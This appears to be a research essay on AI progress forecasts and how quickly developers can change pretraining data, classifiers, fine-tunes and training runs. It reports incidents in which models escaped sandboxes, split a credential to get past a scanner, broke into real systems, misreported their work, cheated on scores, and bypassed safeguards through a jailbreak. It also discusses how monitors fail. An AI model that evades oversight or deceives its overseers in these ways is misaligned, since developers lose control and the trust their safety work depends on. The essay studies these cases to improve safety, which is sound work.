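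METR's assessment of Anthropic is the strongest recent evidence that this could happen soon. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

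Outsiders can check only part of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes METR acknowledging that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing other developers how to go faster.

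The public part relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), Rodriguez reports an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump, Ord puts the speedup at about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the evidence Anthropic left unredacted.

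That may well be true, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. Anthropic now seems to accept the broad conclusion. According to Rodriguez, the company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration (two years of progress in one), a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

The assessment changed some forecasts sharply. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including an automated coder, which a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers; a superhuman AI researcher, which can take over AI research; and a "top-expert-dominating" AI, which can automate all white-collar work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from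 late 2029 to mid-2028. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

After the METR report, the group made new forecasts, which thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group now thinks a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and gives a 35 to 65 percent chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Eli Lifland, another member, moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. That shift of about three years is more than twice the average lead time of a data change, so if a developer plans around a forecast, the forecast could be badly out of date before the filtered model comes out.

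The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI hopes by March 2028 to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. A filter decided on today would, on average, also reach users in March 2028.

The table replaces the 37 months to 2030 with D, the number of months until a milestone, and sets C to six months. It assumes that the decisive system runs on a new base model frozen six months before the system arrives. A value below one is the chance that any suitable freeze comes in time.

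| Milestone | Date used | A release in early March 2028 would be | Generations in time, new measure | Generations in time, ready filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, latest AI Futures forecast | Mid-2027, as an example | 8 months late | 0 | 0.2 |
| Automation of all white-collar work, 35 to 65 percent by this date | End of 2027 | 2 months late | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's AI researcher | March 2028 | At about the same time | 0.5 | 1.5 |
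| Automated coder, Kokotajlo's April median | Mid-2028 | 4 months early | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland's earlier median | Start of 2030 | 22 months early | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Having a filter ready makes a large difference in the middle rows. If the milestone comes at the end of 2027, a developer with a ready filter would expect to get it into one base model in time, while a developer starting from nothing would have about a one-in-six chance of doing so.

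Even these numbers may be too high. If most progress comes from reinforcement learning, the decisive system could be a later version built on a base model that already exists, as GPT-5.1 was probably built on GPT-4o's. No decision made today could then change its pretraining data.

Internal use, by contrast, slightly increases the number of generations left. If a developer's staff can use a model six weeks before the public, and the milestone is the day they start using it, the developer can freeze the data six weeks later than the table assumes. At C = 6, that adds a quarter of a generation.

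### The case for a slower timeline

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the fast forecasts rely on the wrong kind of task, because benchmarks need tasks that a computer can grade and real research is messier. Using OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own AI use, he estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

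Exponential growth would close a 33-fold gap fairly quickly. The gap is about five doublings, so if task lengths doubled every four months, performance on real tasks would trail the benchmarks by 20 months. A milestone forecast for mid-2027 would then come in early 2029, leaving time for two or three generations to carry a new measure. Naam's other claim matters more here because it implies a longer delay. He finds that the length of the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If so, the gap is widening.

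Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* computation was not the cause, but other spending, such as on staff and experiments, could still have contributed.

Well-defined tasks can also understate progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that improvement in AI scores on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even as AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. Still, Naam's data bear more directly on whether AI can do the work of an AI company, which is what the forecasts are about.

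In the newsletter, thezvi takes a position in between, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50 percent. thezvi would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, developers had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. At C = 6, that date would leave time for about two generations with a new measure, or three with a ready filter.

### What acceleration does to the count

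Faster research could produce more base models a year. If C fell from six months to three and 2030 stayed the right end point, the number of chances would double from about four to about eight. But faster research would probably also make the decisive model arrive sooner.

Suppose that model would arrive after D months at the old pace, and that research now goes s times as fast. It arrives after D/s months, and new base models come every C/s months. If preparing a change and getting from freeze to release take as long as before, the number of generations that can carry the change is

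$$N_s = \frac{D/s - (a + R)}{C/s} = \frac{D - s(a + R)}{C}$$

If D = 37, C = 6 and a + R = 12, the change can reach 4.2 generations at the old pace. It can reach 3.4 at Ord's estimate of 1.4 times that pace, 2.2 at METR's central estimate of twice the pace, and only 0.2 at three times the pace. In every case the developer trains about six base models before the deadline, but the filter is ready for fewer of them.

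This assumes that safety work doesn't speed up, which is too pessimistic. Language models already label documents, write synthetic examples and help with code. If preparation also went twice as fast and only the six months from freeze to release stayed fixed, the change could reach 3.2 generations at double the pace. If everything sped up equally, the number would stay at 4.2.

Pretraining and testing are the hardest parts to shorten, and negotiations over how much biology knowledge a commercial model can lose may not speed up much either. Rodriguez points out that faster cycles leave less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

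Faster progress also may not mean more frequent base models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. If each had its own base model, C at Anthropic would be less than two months. More likely, some of the runs were later training stages on a shared base. A company can progress very rapidly this way without creating any new opportunity to filter pretraining data.

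Acceleration would bring new data freezes if it came from advances in pretraining, because a developer can use most such advances only by training a new base model. Pachocki of OpenAI thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come "as soon as 2027", much as a sudden run of results came in mathematics. But he expects alignment and monitoring to improve too slowly to allow the full acceleration. The developer would then have more chances to change the data, but less basis for choosing which change to make.

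### What a slowdown would do

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having another system read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative capabilities once log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70.

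That range is close. From the figure of about 0.76 for the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs, and at the rate of 0.156 a year that METR fitted to the 2026 models, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in

$$\frac{0.76 - 0.70}{0.156} \times 12 \approx 4.6 \text{ months}$$

and 0.68 in a little over six. This is a rough guide, but it suggests that a limit at 0.70 could bind within the next base model or two.

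The effect of a slowdown on pretraining data depends on when in the cycle it happens. Suppose a developer plans its next freeze for March 2027 and will have a filter ready in June. Without a slowdown, the next model is trained on data that have not been through the filter, and at C = 6 the first filtered corpus is frozen in September. If an agreement delays the March freeze by three months, the developer can filter the next model's data. If the agreement instead holds back a model whose pretraining is over, the developer gains time for post-training and runtime safeguards, but the data do not change unless it trains the model again.

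A perplexity limit could easily have the second effect. Developers measure log-perplexity on a trained model, so they might discover that they have crossed the limit only after paying for the run. But they can forecast the result from smaller runs. An agreement that required developers to show this forecast before the data freeze would help data-level interventions more than one that tested only finished models.

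Such a limit would still allow a developer to train a new base model of the same quality, perhaps with better data or lower running costs. OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own code, so removing virology from the corpus would probably have little effect on the score. But the proposal would not require a developer to use the time that way.

Companies are also hard to compare because they use different test texts and tokenizers. One solution is to use another company's test and tokenizer, as Microsoft did. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman as reporting that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test with OpenAI's tokenizer, similar to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Tenobrus still preferred it to limits on computation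 alone, because much of the acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a shared cap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in an essay of 12 September, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a second essay, according to thezvi, he listed five things that AI legislation should include. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI supported his call to slow down, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, opposed it.

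Anthropic supports a slowdown, but it said in the filing for its stock market listing that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Meanwhile, METR was finding that the company had sped up. A safety team would be unwise to count on extra months that no developer has planned.

A slowdown would reduce the number of generations before 2030, but it could still leave the data in a better state. For example, if it lengthened C from six to 12 months and moved the decisive model from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029, the number of generations that could carry a new measure before that model would rise from 0.2 to 2.1.

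### Start now, or spend the effort elsewhere?

Some people could conclude from this that developers should start changing pretraining data at once, and others that they should work on safety measures that take effect sooner. This disagreement is mostly unstated, because forecasters seldom discuss training data and the researchers who study it rarely mention dates.

The people who have shortened their timelines most are calling for a slowdown. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project consider it extremely urgent to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. It would be odd for someone who holds either position to assign scarce staff to filtering, which takes 15 months on average,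 though neither position is about filtering itself.

This conclusion assumes that the decisive base model will be frozen before a filter is ready and that the people who would have worked on the filter can do something useful sooner.

The argument for starting now is compatible with a slower timeline like Naam's and with the position of O'Brien and colleagues, who want filtering used alongside post-training safeguards. It depends on at least one important base model still being to come after mid-2027, and on quicker measures being unable to provide the same protection. If both are true, the long lead time is a reason not to wait. Delaying the decision by a year cuts the number of generations a developer can reach before 2030 from about four to about two at C = 6, and from two to one at C = 12.

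There is still a case for starting work on a new filter even if timelines are short. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Preparation and the time from freeze to release add up to a year, so a filter started now would come too late in that third of cases, but it could still matter in the other two thirds. thezvi argues more generally that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

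Starting now to filter dangerous biology out of pretraining data seems right even on fairly short timelines, at least for a developer that already has a filter. The work might take a few weeks and very little computation, and there is good evidence that filtering removes knowledge. The filter would also remain useful after AI systems begin to automate research, because outside users could still misuse later models.

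Alignment pretraining is harder to justify. It would matter most in the first system to take over AI research, because that system would help build its successors, and AI Futures expects such systems to produce increasingly misaligned work over successive cycles. But that system's pretraining data may be settled before anyone has a good set of documents to add, and the evidence that such documents help large models is weak. A developer with few safety staff would do better to assign most of them to measures that can affect the models it is training now.

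Academic researchers can't adjust the classifiers around a commercial model or fine-tune its weights, but they can train small models on different corpora and publish the data for developers to test, as Tice and colleagues did.

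## How quickly can post-training and runtime safeguards be changed?

The advice to put most safety staff on quicker measures depends on how quick those measures are. The usual claim is that developers can change post-training and runtime safeguards in weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough dated accounts of their own mistakes to test it. That estimate is about right for a new classifier. Switching a model off takes hours. Retraining its behaviour takes a couple of months once people have agreed on the behaviour they want, and fixing a fault that comes out of a long reinforcement-learning run can take longer.

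All these dates come from the companies, which choose what to publish. The companies also usually count from the day someone noticed the problem, which leaves out the time people were exposed to it before then. That period can easily be longer than the time from discovery to the first mitigation.

### Hours to days: rolling back, switching off, changing the rules

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's response to a sycophantic GPT-4o update that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April 2025. Staff watched the early results over the weekend and were sure by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they were trying not to cause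 new problems. The first mitigation came within a day of discovery, and the faulty version was gone about two days after it.

The lasting fix took longer, and OpenAI gives no date for it. When the company announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it was still testing new fixes. The update had combined several changes that each looked good in tests, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, so there may have been no single faulty change to remove. A lasting fix meant another round of post-training. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year, or about one every ten weeks.

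Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even faster. According to the company's statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (Willison, 2026), the US government's order to bar foreign nationals from both models arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users.

Changing a rule can be almost as quick. Fable 5 launched on 9 June with a safeguard that, without telling users, made the model less useful for developing frontier language models. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the promise on 10 June.

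Developers can also stop a model that is still in training. In August 2026, OpenAI set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't rule out a serious breach in another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. On 20 September, an agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the alert came after 15 minutes and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert met its target, but staff took much longer than 30 minutes to stop the run, assuming the 30-minute rule applied to this alert.

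A rollback only works if an earlier version lacks the fault. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because the sycophancy came from the latest update. If a model learned a fault in pretraining, all its earlier versions may have it too.

### Weeks: a new classifier or monitor

The order against Fable 5 followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model to get past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that US government researchers tested it. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

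Building and testing the classifier therefore took at most 18 days from the order, and Anthropic probably spent some of that time talking to the government. In the month before launch, it had also doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards, so it had people ready.

The new classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a small failure would be unlikely to expose anything dangerous. The fix also covers only one jailbreak technique. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so there may never be a permanent fix.

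OpenAI needed more than a classifier for a model that worked on its own for hours or days. This model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong during limited internal use. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later.

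Each of these steps could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can halt a session. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. When staff replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be minor.

The company doesn't give dates for the pause. It announced the mathematical result around May 2026 and restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July. If the pause began after the announcement, the repair took less than two months.

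Anthropic's response to its own incidents took about as long. In July 2026, it discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, which should have had no internet connection but did. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. At first, the earliest incident it found was from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August, it found another from January.

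In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. By 31 August, less than six weeks after the review began, it had built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out, moved its riskiest tests to stronger sandboxes, and restarted both kinds of test. Before the review, nobody had noticed anything for up to seven months.

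The lasting fix would be a model that doesn't take harmful actions when the sandbox fails. In a later assessment, Anthropic simulated the worst incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic's response to the incidents probably doesn't explain this improvement, at least for Opus 5, which came out in July and must have done most of its training before Anthropic knew about them.

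### About two months: a new fine-tune

Teaching a model new behavior tends to take longer, partly because someone has to decide what that behavior should be. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it wrote in the system card that it was working on how the model responds to people in mental or emotional distress. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the resulting update to 3 October, about two months later.

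A runtime measure came only slightly sooner than the retrained model. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would pass sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. It was only testing this in late September, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT that Willison (2025) reproduced, and the retrained model followed within a week.

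The two-month count also starts late. OpenAI had already mentioned mental health and emotional reliance as safety concerns on 2 May, in its account of the GPT-4o affair, and had admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. Measured from that date, the update took five months.

Much of the work had little to do with training. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the team first defined the possible harms, found ways to measure them, and had outside experts review the definitions. More than 170 clinicians helped, for instance by writing ideal answers and rating responses. They agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a response was acceptable, so even with a perfect training method, it would sometimes have been unclear which responses to train for.

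OpenAI estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent, depending on the subject. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, the share of satisfactory responses rose from 27 to 92 percent. But OpenAI reported in a 2026 follow-up that it was still working on cases where the signs of risk are spread over many messages.

### Can AI do the fine-tuning faster?

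In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far AI agents can shorten this work. They studied ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours.

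The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training had closed. If the model started at $s_0$ and finished at $s$, with 1 as a perfect score, that share was

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another would score 0.3, compared with 0.5 under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

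The agents improved the models on all ten faults. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers with experience in safety, 28 in total, each had up to eight hours to devise a method for fixing one fault, drawn from seven of the ten. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

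The most relevant trial for a frontier developer used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. An agent based on a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to improve it on all ten faults at once. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent had a set of around 2,400 training examples that brought the early version's score on a simulated audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

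If this holds up, the training part of a repair could shrink from weeks to days, but the parts before and after it would remain. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so automated researchers would have had no test result to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they caught the agents cheating in 2.4 percent of their trials, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry more about unintentional mistakes than cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), they argue that where people can't easily check the work, automated research could contain systematic errors that both humans and agents miss, leaving a developer confident in a model that is still misaligned.

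### Longer: a new reinforcement-learning run

Reinforcement learning is a common source of these faults. The developer builds thousands of environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and a model that finds a way to cheat in some of them may learn to cheat more generally. How much work it takes to repair this depends heavily on when somebody notices. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had begun writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code during training. Staff went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

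By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments as faulty. After the July incidents it paused the riskier ones again for several weeks, and some were still awaiting human review on 31 August.

More chips can't always shorten a run. In each round, the model attempts a batch of tasks and the developer updates the weights. If a run needs K rounds one after another and the longest attempts last h hours, then it takes at least

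$$T = K \times h$$

hours. The seven test runs behind Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each. Thirty rounds of 34-hour tasks would take six weeks, however many attempts ran side by side. Developers can get round some of this by updating the weights before every attempt has finished, and most training tasks are presumably much shorter, but the direction is clear: as the tasks get longer, so does the time needed to redo the training.

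Two months is a reasonable guess for redoing all post-training from the base model, since Meta took at least about that long to release Muse Spark after it finished pretraining.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that late repairs can fail. OpenAI planned to release it in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond the tasks it had permission for. Mint also reports that OpenAI had made progress on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A model that gives up less easily is also more likely to continue without asking.

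OpenAI would presumably have postponed the release if a few weeks of fine-tuning could have reliably fixed this. GPT-6.2 Astra existed by November, so a successor took at most two months. It isn't clear whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or started from a different base model.

### Why a quick fix may not last

Post-training teaches a model many things at once, and each new round can weaken what an earlier one taught. That is roughly what happened to GPT-4o, whose training had kept flattery under control until OpenAI added new rewards. Any later update can therefore undo a fix, so someone has to keep testing for the old fault.

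A developer may also fix the symptom because it can't find the cause. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its actions are real, but found no single root cause. Mythos 5 had insisted throughout its attack that it was in a simulation, and most attempts to make it clearer that the situation was real did not stop it. One of the new safeguards, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, missed the incident when Anthropic ran it on the old transcripts, because it treated the claim that everything was simulated as true. Monitors that block actions as they happen did catch the incident.

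Runtime safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed. The ability to change a classifier in three weeks helps little while such a gap goes unnoticed. By contrast, a configuration error can't restore knowledge that a model never learned.

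Some of the larger improvements have come with a new model. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The changes to Astra's pretraining data may account for part of this improvement, as may the changes to its later training.

### When someone else has the weights

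Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one can run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks and system prompts, and the developer can't roll back or switch off the copy. The copy still has the refusals it learned in post-training, but fine-tuning removes these more easily than it restores knowledge that was filtered out of the pretraining data.

Developers also run their own models without these safeguards. In all of Anthropic's incidents, the models ran without the usual cyber protections so that testers could measure their capabilities. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents if they had been on.

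The times below are measured from discovery to a working change. Each is based on a few cases at most, and the figure for restarting reinforcement learning is an estimate.

| Measure | Time to change | Protects against | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off or rolling back | Hours to two days | Faults in a model the developer hosts | No sound earlier version exists, or others hold the weights |
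| System prompt or simple access rule | Hours to days | Mild faults in behaviour, use by the wrong people | The model ignores the prompt, or users get round the rule |
| Classifier or monitor | About two to six weeks | Known kinds of misuse, dangerous actions by agents | New jailbreaks, unnoticed gaps, tests run without it, copied weights |
| New fine-tune | About two months, or days if a good test exists and automation works | Behaviour that people can define and measure | Rare or untested faults, later training, attackers who can fine-tune |
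| New reinforcement-learning run | Days if caught early, otherwise one to two months or more | Faults caused by bad rewards | The cause is unknown, or the fault comes from pretraining |
| Filtered pretraining data, for comparison | 9 months on average with a ready filter, 15 with a new one | Dangerous knowledge, even in copied weights | Models already in use, attackers who supply the missing knowledge |

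## Can the change be made without training from scratch?

In the worked example, a new measure takes 15 months to reach users, and seven of those months are spent waiting for a data freeze and pretraining the next model. A developer that could make the change to an existing base model would save those seven months. For behavioural tendencies, such a late change seems to work almost as well as changing the whole corpus, but it works much less well for dangerous knowledge, because adding something to a model is easier than removing what it has learned.

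### Adding good examples late

Tice and colleagues tried adding their documents about well-behaved AI systems at different points in training. They trained one model on about 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, spread throughout training. They trained another on about 500 million tokens of them, added only during midtraining, the last 9 percent of base model training. They also continued pretraining a finished base model for another billion tokens, half from the new documents and half repeated from midtraining.

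Before post-training, the late additions had the larger effect. After post-training, the model that had read the documents throughout did best and chose the misaligned option 13.2 percent of the time, but the model with continued pretraining was close behind at 15.2 percent. The unfiltered model's rate was 34 percent when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. If it did no better than that without the instruction, continued pretraining gave at least

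$$\frac{34 - 15.2}{34 - 13.2} \approx 0.90$$

of the benefit, with less than a tenth of the documents.

The late additions also did slightly less damage to general ability. Both late models averaged two points higher on the seven benchmarks than the model with documents throughout, and two points lower than the unfiltered one. But they lost six points on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, while the model with documents throughout lost two.

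Bad examples also had more effect when they came late. Inserting them late increased misalignment, and the increase survived post-training, whereas spreading them through the whole of training left the finished model no worse than the unfiltered one. Developers should therefore check the text they add late in training especially carefully.

It isn't clear why late documents work so well. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which describes adding text about compassion to an existing model with 8 billion weights, suggests that a model may retain more of what it learns last. The paper also allows that mixing the documents in from the beginning might have worked better.

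In the lead-time formula, a developer that works from an existing base model skips the wait for a freeze, $w$, and the pretraining run, $t$. Only preparation and the stages after pretraining remain:

$$L_{\text{late}} = a + q = 6 + 2 = 8 \text{ months}$$

A change decided in early December 2026 would then reach users in early August 2027 instead of early March 2028. Developers that train base models less often would save more time. A developer that trains one a year would save ten months out of 18.

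To get the full saving, the developer has to repeat post-training and safety testing on a base model it already uses in products it sells. If it prefers to wait for its next base model, it can add the documents during that model's midtraining. The deadline then moves from the start of pretraining to the end, and the average lead time is 11 months.

The larger tests reported earlier, at OpenAI and Anthropic and by Baines and colleagues, all added documents after standard pretraining, so researchers have tested this shortcut on much larger models than the full method. The results were mixed, and adding the documents earlier might have helped. But timing made only a two-point difference after post-training in the small models of Tice and colleagues, so it would be a little surprising if it explained most of the disappointing results in larger models.

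Late additions are also cheap to study. Baines and colleagues took three base models that other organisations had published, two from Google's Gemma 3 family and GLM-4.5-Air, and trained them on their own documents mixed one to one with ordinary training text. A group that can't afford a pretraining run can test its documents on a fairly large model this way.

### Starting partway through pretraining

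A developer that misses the freeze might also add safety data while pretraining is under way. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens each. They kept the data sources the same and varied only when the safety data began: at the start, after 20 percent of the tokens, or after 60 percent. Until then, each model was trained only on text rated as safe, and one further model was trained only on such text throughout.

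The safety data were the rewritten web pages and refusals from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*. In one set of runs, the team also used that paper's tagging method, which inserts a special marker at random points in harmful text so that the model would learn to predict the marker wherever text was unsafe.

Sam and colleagues then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests under two methods of decoding, the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. Standard decoding draws each token from the ten most likely. SafeBeam, the safety-guided search, keeps ten candidate continuations and discards the half most likely to produce the marker next. The table shows which start gave the safest model.

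| Test | Standard decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 to 60 percent | At the start |
| After instruction training | 20 to 60 percent | At the start |
| After further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems | About 20 percent | At the start |
| Attack with text optimised to break the model | Little difference | 20 to 60 percent |

SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the marker, and a model trained with the marker from the beginning has had more training in predicting it. Sam and colleagues found some support for this. A simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the internal activations of models that had started early.

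Standard decoding doesn't use the marker, so the result depends on what the model itself tends to write. The paper hypothesises that safety data may have a deeper effect once a model has learned the basics of language, while very early safety data may teach only shallow rules. This hypothesis doesn't explain why a later start helped SafeBeam against optimised attacks.

Models given safety data later in training also got less of it in total, which makes the effect of timing harder to separate from the effect of amount. But the amount can't be the whole explanation, because the models with the most safety data were not consistently the safest. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under standard decoding, which fits the earlier evidence that filtering is a poor way to shape behaviour.

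A four-month run reaches 60 percent of its tokens after about 2.4 months. If a developer could add examples until then, the deadline would be 2.4 months later and the average lead time would fall from 15 months to 12.6. But the models given examples late had trained only on safe text up to that point, so the developer would still need a filter before the run began. The study did not test whether adding examples late would work for a model that had spent the first 60 percent of its training on unfiltered text.

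### Making a model unlearn

For dangerous knowledge, the quickest option is unlearning, which means further training that aims to remove a subject from a finished model. The simplest version trains the model to predict hazardous text badly. RMU, the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, works on the model's internal activations instead. If $h(x)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is its value before unlearning, RMU minimises

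$$\lVert h(x_{\text{harm}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_{\text{safe}}) - h_0(x_{\text{safe}}) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how strongly to push towards it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on leaving other text alone. The first term turns the model's processing of hazardous text into noise, and the second keeps everything else as it was.

This works well at first. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights. Its score on the WMDP-Bio questions fell from 83.2 to 44.1 percent, with no loss on MMLU. The team then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, and the score rose back to 78.3 percent.

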